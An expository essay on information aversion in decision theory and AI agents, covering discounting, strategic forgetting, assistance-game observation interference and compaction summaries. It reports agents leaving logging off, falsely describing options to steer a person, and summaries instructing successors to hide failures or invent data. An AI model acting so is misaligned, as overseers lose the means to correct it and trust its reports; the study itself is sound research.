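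An agent can also want information but never get around to obtaining it. *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka, 2019) models a person who can learn about their own self-control by spending one period and possibly incurring a cost. A time-consistent person always does this when it is beneficial, but a time-inconsistent person may keep putting it off. An AI agent that kept postponing a check might likewise have no objection to the result.

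### Which artificial agents would have such preferences

Lattimore and Hutter give an exact condition for consistency in an agent that adds up discounted rewards. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent puts at time k on a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k.$$

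In other words, as time passes, all the remaining weights may grow or shrink together, but their proportions must stay the same.

If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only geometric discounting (multiplying by a fixed factor for each step of delay) meets the condition above. At time 2, a reward at time t + 1 is as far away as a reward at time t was at time 1, so it gets the same weight. The condition requires this weight to be a fixed multiple of the weight that the reward at t + 1 had at time 1. The time-1 weights for rewards at t and t + 1 therefore differ by the same factor for every t. The economist Robert Strotz proved this for continuous time in 1955.

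Other patterns can be consistent if the weights are tied to dates instead of delays. An agent that cares equally about every reward up to a fixed date, and about nothing afterwards, never changes its plan. An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead can postpone collecting a reward forever. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a reward of ½ now, ⅔ at the next step, ¾ the step after, and so on, but can collect only once. If it considers only the current step and the next one, it always plans to collect at the next step, and so never collects. They note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth but seldom seem to have this problem, presumably because few games have such a reward structure. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as those caused by rounding errors, can cause only small losses.

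Most reinforcement learning uses geometric discounting, largely for convenience, and this keeps its agents' preferences consistent over time. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) points out that Paul Samuelson, who introduced this form of discounting in 1937, called its assumptions arbitrary, and that almost every alternative leads to inconsistency.

Even geometric discounting is inconsistent if the discount factor changes. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies agents that know their discount factor will change. Suppose an agent uses a factor of 0.9 per day today and will use 0.5 from tomorrow. Faced with the original task, it values staying ignorant at about 0.92 and finding out at about 0.77, so it declines to find out. Retraining an agent with a lower discount factor could create the same conflict between its old and new versions,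 if the old version could foresee the change.

Inconsistency leads to information aversion only if the agent predicts that its preferences will change. In the task example, a naive agent would expect to do the task whatever it learned, so it would value finding out and not finding out equally, at 1.25. If it happened to find out and the payoff was 1.5, it would skip the task. An observer would see a broken plan but no attempt to avoid information. The agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is also naive, since it never anticipates changing its mind.

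*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a sophisticated agent as one that looks for a strategy none of its future selves would want to abandon. Lattimore and Hutter model this as a game in which each time step has its own player. In one example, an agent can take an immediate reward that it values at 8 or continue with a plan that it values at 9. But its next self would change the plan to one that the present self values at only 5, so the agent takes the immediate reward. They prove that, under their assumptions, a strategy that no future self would want to abandon always exists. However, there may be several such strategies with different results, which they consider a further reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

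Some researchers are building learning systems that do this. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) studies learning with non-exponential discount functions. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) treats learning as a game between the agent's current self and all its future selves, and searches for an equilibrium. If such a method worked perfectly on the task example, the agent would learn to decline the information. Replacing naive replanning with equilibrium play stops the agent from making plans that it won't carry out, but it also gives the agent a reason to keep its later selves ignorant, which it wouldn't need to do if it could bind itself to its plan.

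### Time preferences of language models

Nobody chooses a discount function for a language model's decisions about money or work, so researchers infer one from its answers. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that all the models it tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. But Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard 27-question survey and found that models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people. The studies used different models and different questions, so the difference in results may not reflect a trend over time.

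The shape of a model's discount curve matters more here than its steepness. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's answers closely fit a hyperbolic curve, on which each extra day of delay matters less the further away it is. The hyperbolic fit also improved as models got larger. The paper takes this to mean that larger models put considerable weight on the future. It could also mean that they are prone to reversing their preferences, since an agent that applies the same hyperbolic curve again each day will change its plans.

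*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger amount later, and calculated the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. An agent that discounts geometrically would have the same rate at every delay.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
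| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

The rate was higher at one month than at one year for 14 of the 16 models, as present bias predicts. But the effect is small. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the least patient model at one month, the rates at one month and six months imply a β of about 0.99. With that β and a task that costs 1, today's self and tomorrow's self would disagree only about payoffs between 1 and roughly 1.01, so the agent would have very little reason to avoid information. *EconEvals* suggests that the models may have been allowing for the trouble of arranging a later payment, which would produce the same pattern even without present bias.

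Some small models barely have a stable preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept raising the later of two rewards until a model changed its answer. When it reasoned step by step, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose $31 now over $620 in a week, citing inflation. In another test, models had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. About half the time, a related Qwen model chose the larger sum, which would arrive too late, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. The best commercial models chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

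Prompts also change the preferences that models express. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) found that reasoning models chose later rewards when prompts encouraged them to think about the future. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong et al., 2026) tested 12 older models on questions about preferences, including those about risk and time. The larger and more advanced models gave more human-like and less rational answers, but telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers somewhat more rational. An agent and a successor running the same model could therefore have different preferences if their prompts differ.

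More basically, a discount curve measured at a single moment can't show time inconsistency. By Lattimore and Hutter's condition, an agent with a hyperbolic curve is consistent if it keeps its original weight for each date. To find a reversal, an experimenter has to ask the agent again when the earlier date arrives. Even then, a reversal may reflect a change in the agent's circumstances rather than in its attitude to delay. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that inferring reversals from observed choices requires assumptions about the agent's utilities.

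In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov (2026) follows agents through 20 steps and records when each first claims a reward that it could have waited for. Among agents that claimed early, those that deliberated longer more often argued both for waiting and for claiming in the same passage. An early claim shows a change in preference only if the agent had planned to wait, since an impatient agent with consistent preferences would also claim early. A test for strategic ignorance would also have to let the agent give up some reward at the start to keep its later self from learning how much waiting was worth.

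## Forgetting, and withholding knowledge from successors and overseers

An agent that has already learned something can still delete the record, leave the fact out of its notes, or hide it from an overseer, meaning a person or system that can correct or stop the agent. Whether this helps the agent depends on whether an overseer or a successor acts next. A successor is whatever later acts on what the agent leaves behind, such as the agent's own later self, a fresh session or a replacement model.

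Some agents that would refuse evidence, and might delete an unopened file, have no reason to destroy evidence they have already seen. Once the risk-weighted agent has learned that state 3 is excluded, it prefers L2, and so will any successor with the same attitude to risk. Once the maxmin agent has heard whether the coin and the ball match, it and its later self both consider the bet too risky.

An agent with time-inconsistent preferences has a reason to withhold information from its later self, because it may want its later self to do a task that the later self would refuse if it knew the payoff.

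An agent that gets utility from its beliefs may also want to forget, whether or not its utility function is curved. With v(p) = p, it is indifferent about hearing the news in advance. If it hears bad news, p drops to 0, and it would be happier if it could forget the news and return p to ½.

### Leaving no note

In the earlier example, a task costs 1 and pays either 3 or 1.5, and tomorrow's self will do it only if the expected payoff is at least 2 (at exactly 2 it is indifferent, and we assume it goes ahead). If today's self finds that the payoff is 1.5, a note saying so would make tomorrow's self refuse. Without the note, tomorrow's self would do the task if it still expected the average payoff. The task is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 to today's self, so it would rather leave no note.

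This fails if the successor knows that the agent looked. If the agent had found a payoff of 3, it would have left a note, because the note would guarantee that the successor did the task. A successor that finds no note can therefore work out that the payoff is 1.5, and it refuses.

Now suppose there is a probability q that the agent never looked. If it did look, it passes on good news and hides bad news. The successor finds no note in two cases:

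- The agent never looked, which has probability q. The payoff is then equally likely to be 3 or 1.5.
- The agent looked and found 1.5, which has probability (1 − q)/2.

The probability that the payoff is 3, given that there is no note, is therefore

$$P(3\mid\text{no note})=\frac{q/2}{q+(1-q)/2}=\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

The expected payoff is 1.5 plus 1.5 times this probability. The successor does the task if

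$$1.5+1.5\cdot\frac{q}{1+q}\ \ge\ 2,$$

which simplifies to 3q ≥ 1 + q, or q ≥ ½. Hiding bad news works only if the agent is at least as likely not to have looked as to have looked.

Below that threshold, being able to hide bad news makes the agent worse off. Let q be 0.4. If the successor could count on the agent to report whatever it found, it would take a missing note to mean that the agent hadn't looked, and would do the task. That is worth an average of 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × ½ × 2 = 1.1 to the agent. If the successor expects the agent to hide bad news, it refuses the task whenever there is no note, and the average falls to 0.6 × ½ × 2 = 0.6. The whole loss comes from cases where the agent never looked and has nothing to hide. Such an agent would benefit from a log that it couldn't edit.

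Economists call the general result unravelling. Suppose a seller has an inspection report that grades a car from 1 to 10, and buyers know that the seller has it. A seller with a 10 shows the report. Buyers then assume that a seller who shows nothing has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 shows the report too, and so on down the grades, until buyers assume that a seller who shows nothing has a 1. The argument requires that the seller can show the report for free and can't forge it, and that buyers know the seller has one.

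An agent that can forge notes would write "the payoff is 3" in both cases, because it wants the task done at either payoff. A successor that understands this ignores the note and does the task based on the average of 2.25. The agent then gets 1.25 on average, compared with 1.00 when its notes are reliable and its successor knows that it looked. An agent that wants to keep its successor ignorant can therefore gain from a reputation for unreliable notes.

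### Managing one's own memory

*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) models a person's memory as a game of this kind. Today's self learns something about its ability and can change the chance that tomorrow's self will remember it, for instance by going over praise repeatedly, tearing up a letter or avoiding people who would raise the subject. The person can lose memories but can't invent them. Tomorrow's self doesn't know what it has forgotten, but it knows that it had a motive to forget bad news and allows for this.

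Let g be the probability that there was no bad news, and λ the probability that the person remembers bad news if there was some. If tomorrow's self recalls no bad news, the probability that there really was none is

$$r=\frac{g}{g+(1-g)(1-\lambda)}.$$

Someone who always remembers bad news has λ = 1, so r = 1 and they can trust a clear memory completely. If they always forget it, λ = 0 and r falls to g, so they learn nothing from a clear memory.

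For example, suppose a project will succeed with probability 0.4 if there was bad news and 0.8 if there wasn't, with both cases equally likely. Success is worth 1. The effort required, measured in the same units, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and tomorrow's self will see it before deciding whether to go ahead. Let β be 0.75 and δ be 1. After bad news, today's self wants the project to go ahead if the effort is below 0.4. If tomorrow's self remembers the news, it will go ahead only if the effort is below 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

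Suppose tomorrow's self trusts its memory completely. If it recalls no bad news, it will go ahead with any project that costs up to 0.6. Forgetting would save the projects that cost between 0.3 and 0.4, but it would also start projects that cost between 0.4 and 0.6, which today's self considers mistakes. The average gain is 0.005 and the average loss is 0.02, so the person chooses to remember.

Suppose instead that tomorrow's self assumes it would have forgotten any bad news. It then puts the chance of success at 0.6 and goes ahead at costs up to 0.45. Forgetting still gains 0.005 but now loses only about 0.001, because tomorrow's self is less overconfident, so the person chooses to forget. In both cases, today's self does what tomorrow's self expects.

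Bénabou and Tirole prove that this pattern holds generally when forgetting takes no effort. People with a weak present bias always remember bad news, and people with a strong one always forget it. For people in between, always remembering, always forgetting, and sometimes forgetting can each be self-sustaining. In the example, the boundaries are at β = 0.8 and β = ⅔.

Forgetting is worse on average in this example, as judged by today's self before any news arrives:

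| | Always remembers | Always forgets |
|---|---|---|
| There was bad news | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| There was no bad news | 0.300 | 0.259 |
| Average | 0.188 | 0.169 |

Forgetting helps a little when there was bad news but does more harm when there wasn't, because a person who tends to forget bad news can't be sure that there was none. Bénabou and Tirole compare this to a ruler whose courtiers are afraid to bring bad news. They prove that forgetting always does more harm than good when costs are uniformly distributed, as they are here. It can help overall if tomorrow's self will rarely face a cost high enough to deter it.

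Forgetting differs in an important way from the strategic ignorance in Carrillo and Mariotti's model. An agent deciding whether to look doesn't yet know what it will find, so it weighs the good and bad cases together, whereas an agent deciding whether to forget already has the bad news, so it ignores the harm that its habit of forgetting does in the good cases. It may therefore keep forgetting even if it would have preferred, before getting the news, to be unable to forget. Bénabou and Tirole mention Charles Darwin's remedy of immediately writing down any fact that went against his results, because he found that such facts slipped his mind more easily than favorable ones.

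All of this assumes that the later self is suspicious enough of gaps in its memory. If it assumed there had been no bad news whenever it remembered none, the agent with the task could hide bad news at any value of q. Bénabou and Tirole find that their main results still hold if the later self only partly allows for its own forgetting, as long as it isn't too naive.

### When other people react

An agent with standard preferences may also want to suppress information if other people will react to it. Suppose two farmers each own a field. One field will flood, with equal probability for each, and the other will produce a crop worth 100. Each farmer's utility is the square root of their income. If they agree now to split the crop, each will certainly get 50, a utility of about 7.07.

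If a forecaster announces which field will flood before the two farmers agree to share their income, the farmer with the dry field will refuse to share. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing, for an average utility of 5. A certain income of 25 would give the same utility. Since sharing equally would guarantee each farmer 50, each would pay up to 25 to stop the announcement. Both maximize expected utility, and neither objects to knowledge as such.

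In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer asks how much a whole community should pay for everyone to learn the future state of the world at once, and answers "NONE" (quoted in the blog post *social value of homo economicus*, 2009). For the farmers, the news has negative value, because it destroys their chance to insure each other.

A farmer who got the forecast secretly could agree to share only if their own field was going to flood, which would raise their average utility to about 8.54. But if the neighbor knew about the forecast, an offer to share would be a sign that the neighbor's field was the dry one, so the neighbor would refuse and both farmers would be back at 5. A farmer might therefore turn down a forecast that the neighbor could see arriving. The forecast isn't free in the sense that Good's theorem requires, because accepting it removes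 the option of sharing, even though refusing it looks like information aversion.

### An assistant that shares its overseer's goal

The farmers' interests conflict once they know which field will flood. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that some of the problem remains even when everyone wants the same thing. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share a goal, but only the person knows exactly what it is. In the version the paper studies, neither can see everything that is going on.

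They define interference as choosing an action that gives the person a less informative view of the world than another action with the same effects and immediate reward. One view is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other by deleting details or adding noise.

If the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, it never needs to interfere. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −½ on average, so the person doesn't run it. With a log, the person runs it only after a successful installation, for an average of ½. The assistant therefore turns logging on.

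An assistant with a different goal might not keep a log. Suppose the installation works 80% of the time and the assistant only wants the experiment to run. Without a log, the experiment is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 to the person on average, so the person always runs it. With a log, the person would run it only when the installation had worked, which is 80% of the time. The assistant therefore leaves logging off, and the person gets 0.4 on average instead of 0.8.

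Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why an assistant that does share the person's goal might still interfere.

**The assistant knows something that it can't say.** The person asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the other software on the machine, and all it can do is hide entries from the list. If one of four available versions is compatible, a person choosing at random gets a working version a quarter of the time, but always gets one if the assistant hides the other three. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to interfere in this way if it can send the person unlimited messages. They add that messages take time to read and can be misunderstood, so the problem may persist even when the assistant can write to the person.

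**The assistant can misdescribe an option to learn what the person prefers.** The person is choosing between two computers on a cluster. They care a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the brand of processor. Both computers are built for ordinary processors, so if the assistant described them honestly, the person's choice would reveal only their preference about brand. The assistant falsely describes one as built for graphics chips, watches which one the person picks, and uses the answer in later decisions. It wouldn't need to do this if the person could tell it what they prefer.

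**The person makes mistakes.** The person must choose between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which reveals which setting is better and by how much, or a summary, which reveals only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that the person picks each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its expected utility, so the person makes more mistakes when less is at stake. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average and the person picks it 98% of the time, for an average result of about 3.93. With the manual, the person picks it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average of about 3.86, which is slightly worse than with the summary.

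In the calculation, the person does worse with the manual only because they sometimes read in it that the choice hardly matters. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the manual is easier to misread because it is longer, but the calculation doesn't include length. They call for tests with human subjects, which could show whether real people would also do worse with the manual.

Emmons and colleagues reconcile the CUDA example, in which the person gains from seeing less, with Good's theorem by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. Deleting one version from the list removes information if the person doesn't know why it is missing. But if the person knows that the assistant always deletes exactly the incompatible versions, they can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which they couldn't tell from the full list.

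They prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere in this broader sense. The reason is much the same as in Good's proof. If the assistant switches to a more informative policy, the person can ignore the extra information and do as well as before.

The theorem assumes that the person plays their part perfectly. In the cluster example, they would have to pick the first computer as a code for "I prefer graphics chips", even if they would rather use the second. People are unlikely to do this unless they have agreed on the code in advance. If the person simply picks the computer they like better, or makes mistakes, the assistant may do best by interfering even in the broader sense.

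Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Avoiding the word is reasonable for the CUDA list but less so for the cluster, where the trick works only because the person believes a false description. An overseer would have good reason to object to the trick even if the assistant meant well.

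They also simulated a game in which the person chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers. The person sees only the first, while the assistant sees the second for some of the products and can hide products from the person. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which amounts to making the choice itself. When the person chose more carefully, hiding too many products wasted what the person knew. When the assistant had no private knowledge, hiding products only did harm, as the theory predicts.

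### Telling the causes apart

An agent that leaves an important fact out of a note or report may not have known the fact or understood that it mattered, so an observer should check this before looking for a motive. If the agent did know, the observer can change the situation and see whether it still omits the fact.

| Why the agent withholds or avoids the fact | The successor or overseer now has the agent's goals | The two can now communicate freely and without error | The fact no longer affects any decision |
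|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| Limits on communication or reasoning | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Risk-weighting or ambiguity aversion | Continues | Continues | Usually stops |
| Utility from its own beliefs | Continues | Continues | Continues |

The time-inconsistent agent belongs in the first row because its conflict of interest is with its later self. It would leave a full note for a successor that valued the task as it does today. Risk-weighted and ambiguity-averse agents avoid facts they haven't yet learned, so the observer should offer them an unopened file. Their row includes the word "usually" because agents that nest their risk measure, such as the one in the two-coin example, are exceptions.

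Another test is to have the agent send the record to its overseer and then lose access to it. An agent that is trying to influence the overseer would object, but one that only wants to protect its own beliefs would not, since it would never have to read the record again.

These tests work less well when there are several causes at once. A real assistant may have goals slightly different from its supervisor's, a strict length limit on its reports and a supervisor who skims them. Removing one cause might then reduce the omissions without ending them. An agent that recognizes the test may also behave differently during it.

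### What language-model agents leave for later sessions

Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task regularly replaces most of its history with a summary that it writes itself. Developers call this compaction. Other agents keep notes between sessions. In one of the set-ups in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), a personal assistant adds, rewrites or deletes entries in a notebook after each conversation, and is told that the notebook is all it will remember. Such an agent has all the control over its successor's memory that Bénabou and Tirole's model requires and, unlike the people in that model, can also write down things that never happened.

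Much of what these notes leave out is probably information the agent never worked out. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had models play 56 small games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its full history. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four.

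The designers could state all the rules of each game in 300 characters, so the note's length wasn't the main problem. When each writer could also consult the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. With this access, the share of a game's rules in gpt-6.1-sol's notes rose from 24% to 47%. Asking writers to record their evidence or keep a structured list made little difference. These results suggest that the writers left rules out because they didn't know them, since access to more records would have given writers who were hiding knowledge no reason to reveal more.

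AI agents can also forget instructions during a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose limited internal use the company paused after it showed new kinds of failure. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember helped the model stay aligned for longer. This suggests that the forgetting was largely due to limited ability.

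Notes can contain false information as well as gaps. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) checked summaries by two small open models against a record of what each agent was allowed to do. On new tasks, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's contained a restriction that didn't exist. False approvals were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. These rates are probably underestimates, because the AI readers that confirmed the errors saw only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged.

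In one case, a manager approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. The summary mentioned the approval but not the withdrawal, and the successor renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the successor didn't rename the folder in any of four runs. Across two sets of runs with false approvals, the same kind of edit cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. In a later set, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 out of 48.

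Leaving out the withdrawal has the same effect as hiding bad news from a successor that would otherwise stop. But the overall pattern doesn't look like concealment, because invented restrictions were more common than invented approvals, and a restriction only makes the successor's job harder. In the development tasks, most of these restrictions followed the agent's earlier guess about needing approval. The instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with a clear statement of where such requirements come from cut unsupported restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks.

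Successors may also be too trusting for unravelling to protect them. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells the agent to delete some test results without checking first. The agent saves a note that the user doesn't want to be asked to confirm actions in general. A later session gets a request to cancel a home care visit during which a patient receives eye drops for glaucoma. The patient's son will be there that day but isn't trained to give the drops. The agent raised the problem in all ten runs without the note, and cancelled the visit without comment in all ten runs with it. In those runs, it never considered whether the note went beyond what the user had said, so it would be easy to mislead on purpose.

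The clearest signs of intentional withholding come from OpenAI's training runs. Chu reports that OpenAI found summaries that instructed the successor model to hide failures, or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's training summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says better grading reduced the rate in later runs. In a separate report, a successor followed restrictions that its predecessor had made up. Willison (2026), in *Self-generated prompt injections in compaction summaries*, describes the models as "deliberately subverting themselves".

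The instructions to hide failures are closer to withholding knowledge from an overseer than from a successor. The model writing the summary tells its successor about the failure, or at least what to do about one, to keep someone else from finding out. A conflict of interest would explain this well, since a model that gets higher scores when its failures go unnoticed has a reason to hide them even if it maximizes expected utility. An agent that disliked knowing about the failure would have more reason to leave it out of the summary.

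## Whether committing to a plan removes the aversion

The risk-weighted, ambiguity-averse and time-inconsistent agents avoid information because they expect to use it later in a way they now dislike. Most of these results assume sophisticated choice, and they change if the agent is resolute, that is, if it sticks to its original plan.

In the example with L1 and L2, the sophisticated agent refuses to find out whether state 3 holds because the news could make it switch from L1 to L2. A resolute agent can find out and take L1 anyway. It then gets L1's payoff in every state, so finding out leaves its score unchanged at 10/36.

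The agent would gain from a different report, one that tells it whether state 1 holds. Its best plan would then be to take L1 in state 1 and L2 otherwise. That plan yields 2, 4 and 0 in the three states and scores 26/36.

Committing to a plan works in much the same way for the other two agents. The maxmin agent can plan to take the bet on heads whether or not the coin and the ball match, and the bet is still worth 0.1. The agent with the unpleasant task can plan to do it at either payoff, and that plan is worth 1.25 whether or not the agent learns the payoff first.

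### Why more evidence can't hurt a resolute agent

Ye proves a general version of this result by comparing the plans that different sources of evidence make available. Suppose one weather forecast is right 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. Someone who follows the better forecast carries an umbrella on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry days, which is impossible with the worse one. But someone with the better forecast can match the results of following the worse one by following the better forecast with probability 7/8 and doing the opposite with probability 1/8. They then carry an umbrella on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days.

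One source is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first source's reports can reproduce the second's, but not the reverse. Ye shows that this is true exactly when, in every possible decision, the first source allows every plan that the second allows, and in some decision it allows at least one more.

The best plan in a larger set can't be worse than the best plan in a smaller set it contains, as long as the agent judges both sets by the same standard. So an agent that is certain to follow the plan that was best at the start never prefers less informative evidence. The same holds for deciding at once, which amounts to using a source that reveals nothing.

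This argument does not require expected utility. It also covers rules that only sort options into permissible and impermissible, provided that adding options to a menu never makes an impermissible option permissible. Ye notes that most of the rival theories meet this condition, but regret theory, in which an option's appeal depends on what else the agent could have chosen, does not.

An agent that commits to a plan can benefit from evidence without trusting its own reading of it. In Ye's version of the unmarked clock, which has four positions, a winning bet gains 40 cents and a losing one costs 60. An observer who looks and conditionalizes buys the losing bet every time. A resolute observer can look and buy neither bet, or plan to buy whichever bet seems worse after looking. If the observer registers the reading correctly 80% of the time and otherwise mistakes it for a neighboring one, the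 second plan gains 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 20 cents on average.

### The price of resolve

After learning that state 3 doesn't hold, the agent scores L2 at 11/9 and L1 at 10/9. To carry out its plan to choose L1, it must give up 1/9 of a unit by its current scoring. Ye reports that sophisticated choice is the majority view in the literature on the value of evidence, mainly because choosing an option one likes less looks irrational.

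The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice, argued that the alternatives to it are worse. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes McClennen's example. An agent prefers a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. It can enter a game that gives it a 34% chance to choose between the certain $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise pays nothing. Or it can stay out and take a 34% chance of $2,401, with $1 otherwise.

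At the start, the agent's favorite plan is to enter and gamble, since that gives it a 33% chance of $2,500. The results depend on how it handles the second choice:

- A naive agent enters, changes its mind and takes the $2,400 if it gets the chance. Its prospect is then $1 worse in every case than the one it turned down.
- A sophisticated agent foresees this and stays out, though it would rather have entered and gambled.
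- A resolute agent enters and gambles, so it gets its favorite prospect.

McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) concludes that agents who violate independence need not end up with a plan that is certain to leave them worse off than another they could have followed. Naive agents typically can end up with such a plan.

Whether this justifies acting against one's current preferences may depend on what an agent is. Ye, following Buchak, suggests that resolve makes more sense for a single agent extended over time than for a series of momentary agents with separate interests. For an AI agent whose later steps run in a fresh session, this is partly an engineering question, because the system has to pass the plan to the new session and make that session follow it.

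Resolve also makes planning harder. Many planning programs use dynamic programming, which works backward from the end of a problem, finding the best choice at each point without considering how the agent got there. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains that this method no longer works once choices may depend on the rest of the plan. The agent must compare whole plans, and the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of possible findings. The agent also needs a policy for findings it didn't anticipate.

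Finally, a resolute agent may accept evidence and then do what it would have done anyway, as it does with L1. Ye's theorem rules out a preference for less evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that more evidence will improve the agent's choices.

### Preferences that count past risks

An agent wouldn't need resolve if its later preferences agreed with its plan. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, proposed preferences of this kind, in which a risk the agent has already run still counts in its later choices. Lotito quotes his remark that such a risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than having become irrelevant.

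When Machina's agent learns that state 3 doesn't hold, its calculation still includes the ½ chance of getting 0. So it still scores L1 at 10/36 and L2 at 5/36, and willingly takes L1.

The agent gives up what Machina calls consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Suppose a second agent has the same attitude to risk but knew from the beginning that state 3 was impossible. The two agents now have the same beliefs and options, but only the second takes L2, so an observer would need to know each agent's history to predict its choice. It is also unclear how much history should count, since an agent could hardly keep track of every risk it had ever run.

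*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) recounts how the economist Peter Hammond used consequentialism to argue for expected utility. Hammond has since rebuilt the argument on a related condition. Lotito's review shows that an agent with Allais preferences has to give up at least one attractive principle. The same is true in the example with L1 and L2.

| Agent | What it does | Score at the start | What it gives up |
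|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Looks, then switches to L2 | 5/36 | Carrying out its plan |
| Sophisticated | Refuses to look and takes L1 | 10/36 | Treating a plan the same whether it acts in steps or all at once |
| Resolute | Looks and takes L1 reluctantly | 10/36 | Choosing only by what can still happen |
| Machina's | Looks and takes L1 willingly | 10/36 | Choosing only by what can still happen |

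Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, do something similar for maxmin agents. Their agent conditionalizes only some of the probability functions in its set, and its earlier plan determines which ones. In their version of Ellsberg's urn, a third of the balls are black and between a quarter and five-twelfths are red. If the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and conditionalizes every function, the probability of black ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. It then prefers to bet on black rather than red, even if it had planned to bet on "red or yellow".

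To prevent this, an agent whose bet doesn't pay on yellow keeps only the functions that favor black, and one whose bet pays on yellow keeps only those that favor red. Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option that pays 19/36 on either black or red. The first agent must now put the probability of black at 19/36 or more, and the second at 17/36 or less. Both agents started with the same set of probabilities and heard the same news, but their ranges no longer overlap because they were offered different bets.

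### Restricting the set of probabilities

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) let a maxmin agent conditionalize every probability function in its set, but they restrict which sets it can start with. They call a set rectangular if it contains every function made by taking the probabilities of the possible findings from one member and, for each finding, the probabilities given that finding from any member. They prove that a maxmin agent's preferences stay consistent over time if and only if its set is rectangular and it conditionalizes every function in it.

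With a rectangular set, the agent can calculate an option's lowest expected value in two steps. It first calculates the lowest expected value given each possible finding, then the lowest average of those values. Good's proof therefore works again, with the lowest average in place of the ordinary one.

Making the agent's set rectangular discards its knowledge that 30 of the 90 balls in the earlier Ellsberg urn are black. On one function in the original set, two-thirds of the balls are yellow and none are red. On another, none are yellow and two-thirds are red, so a ball that isn't yellow has a 1/3 chance of being black. A rectangular set must also contain the combination in which two-thirds of the balls are yellow and a third of the rest are black. This combination gives black a probability of 1/9, although the agent knows that it is 1/3.

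Another combination makes black certain, so the bet on "red or yellow" is worth nothing in the worst case, while "black or yellow" is still worth $3.33. The agent chooses "black or yellow" with or without the news about yellow, so it has no reason to avoid the news. But it no longer makes the choice that maxmin was meant to explain.

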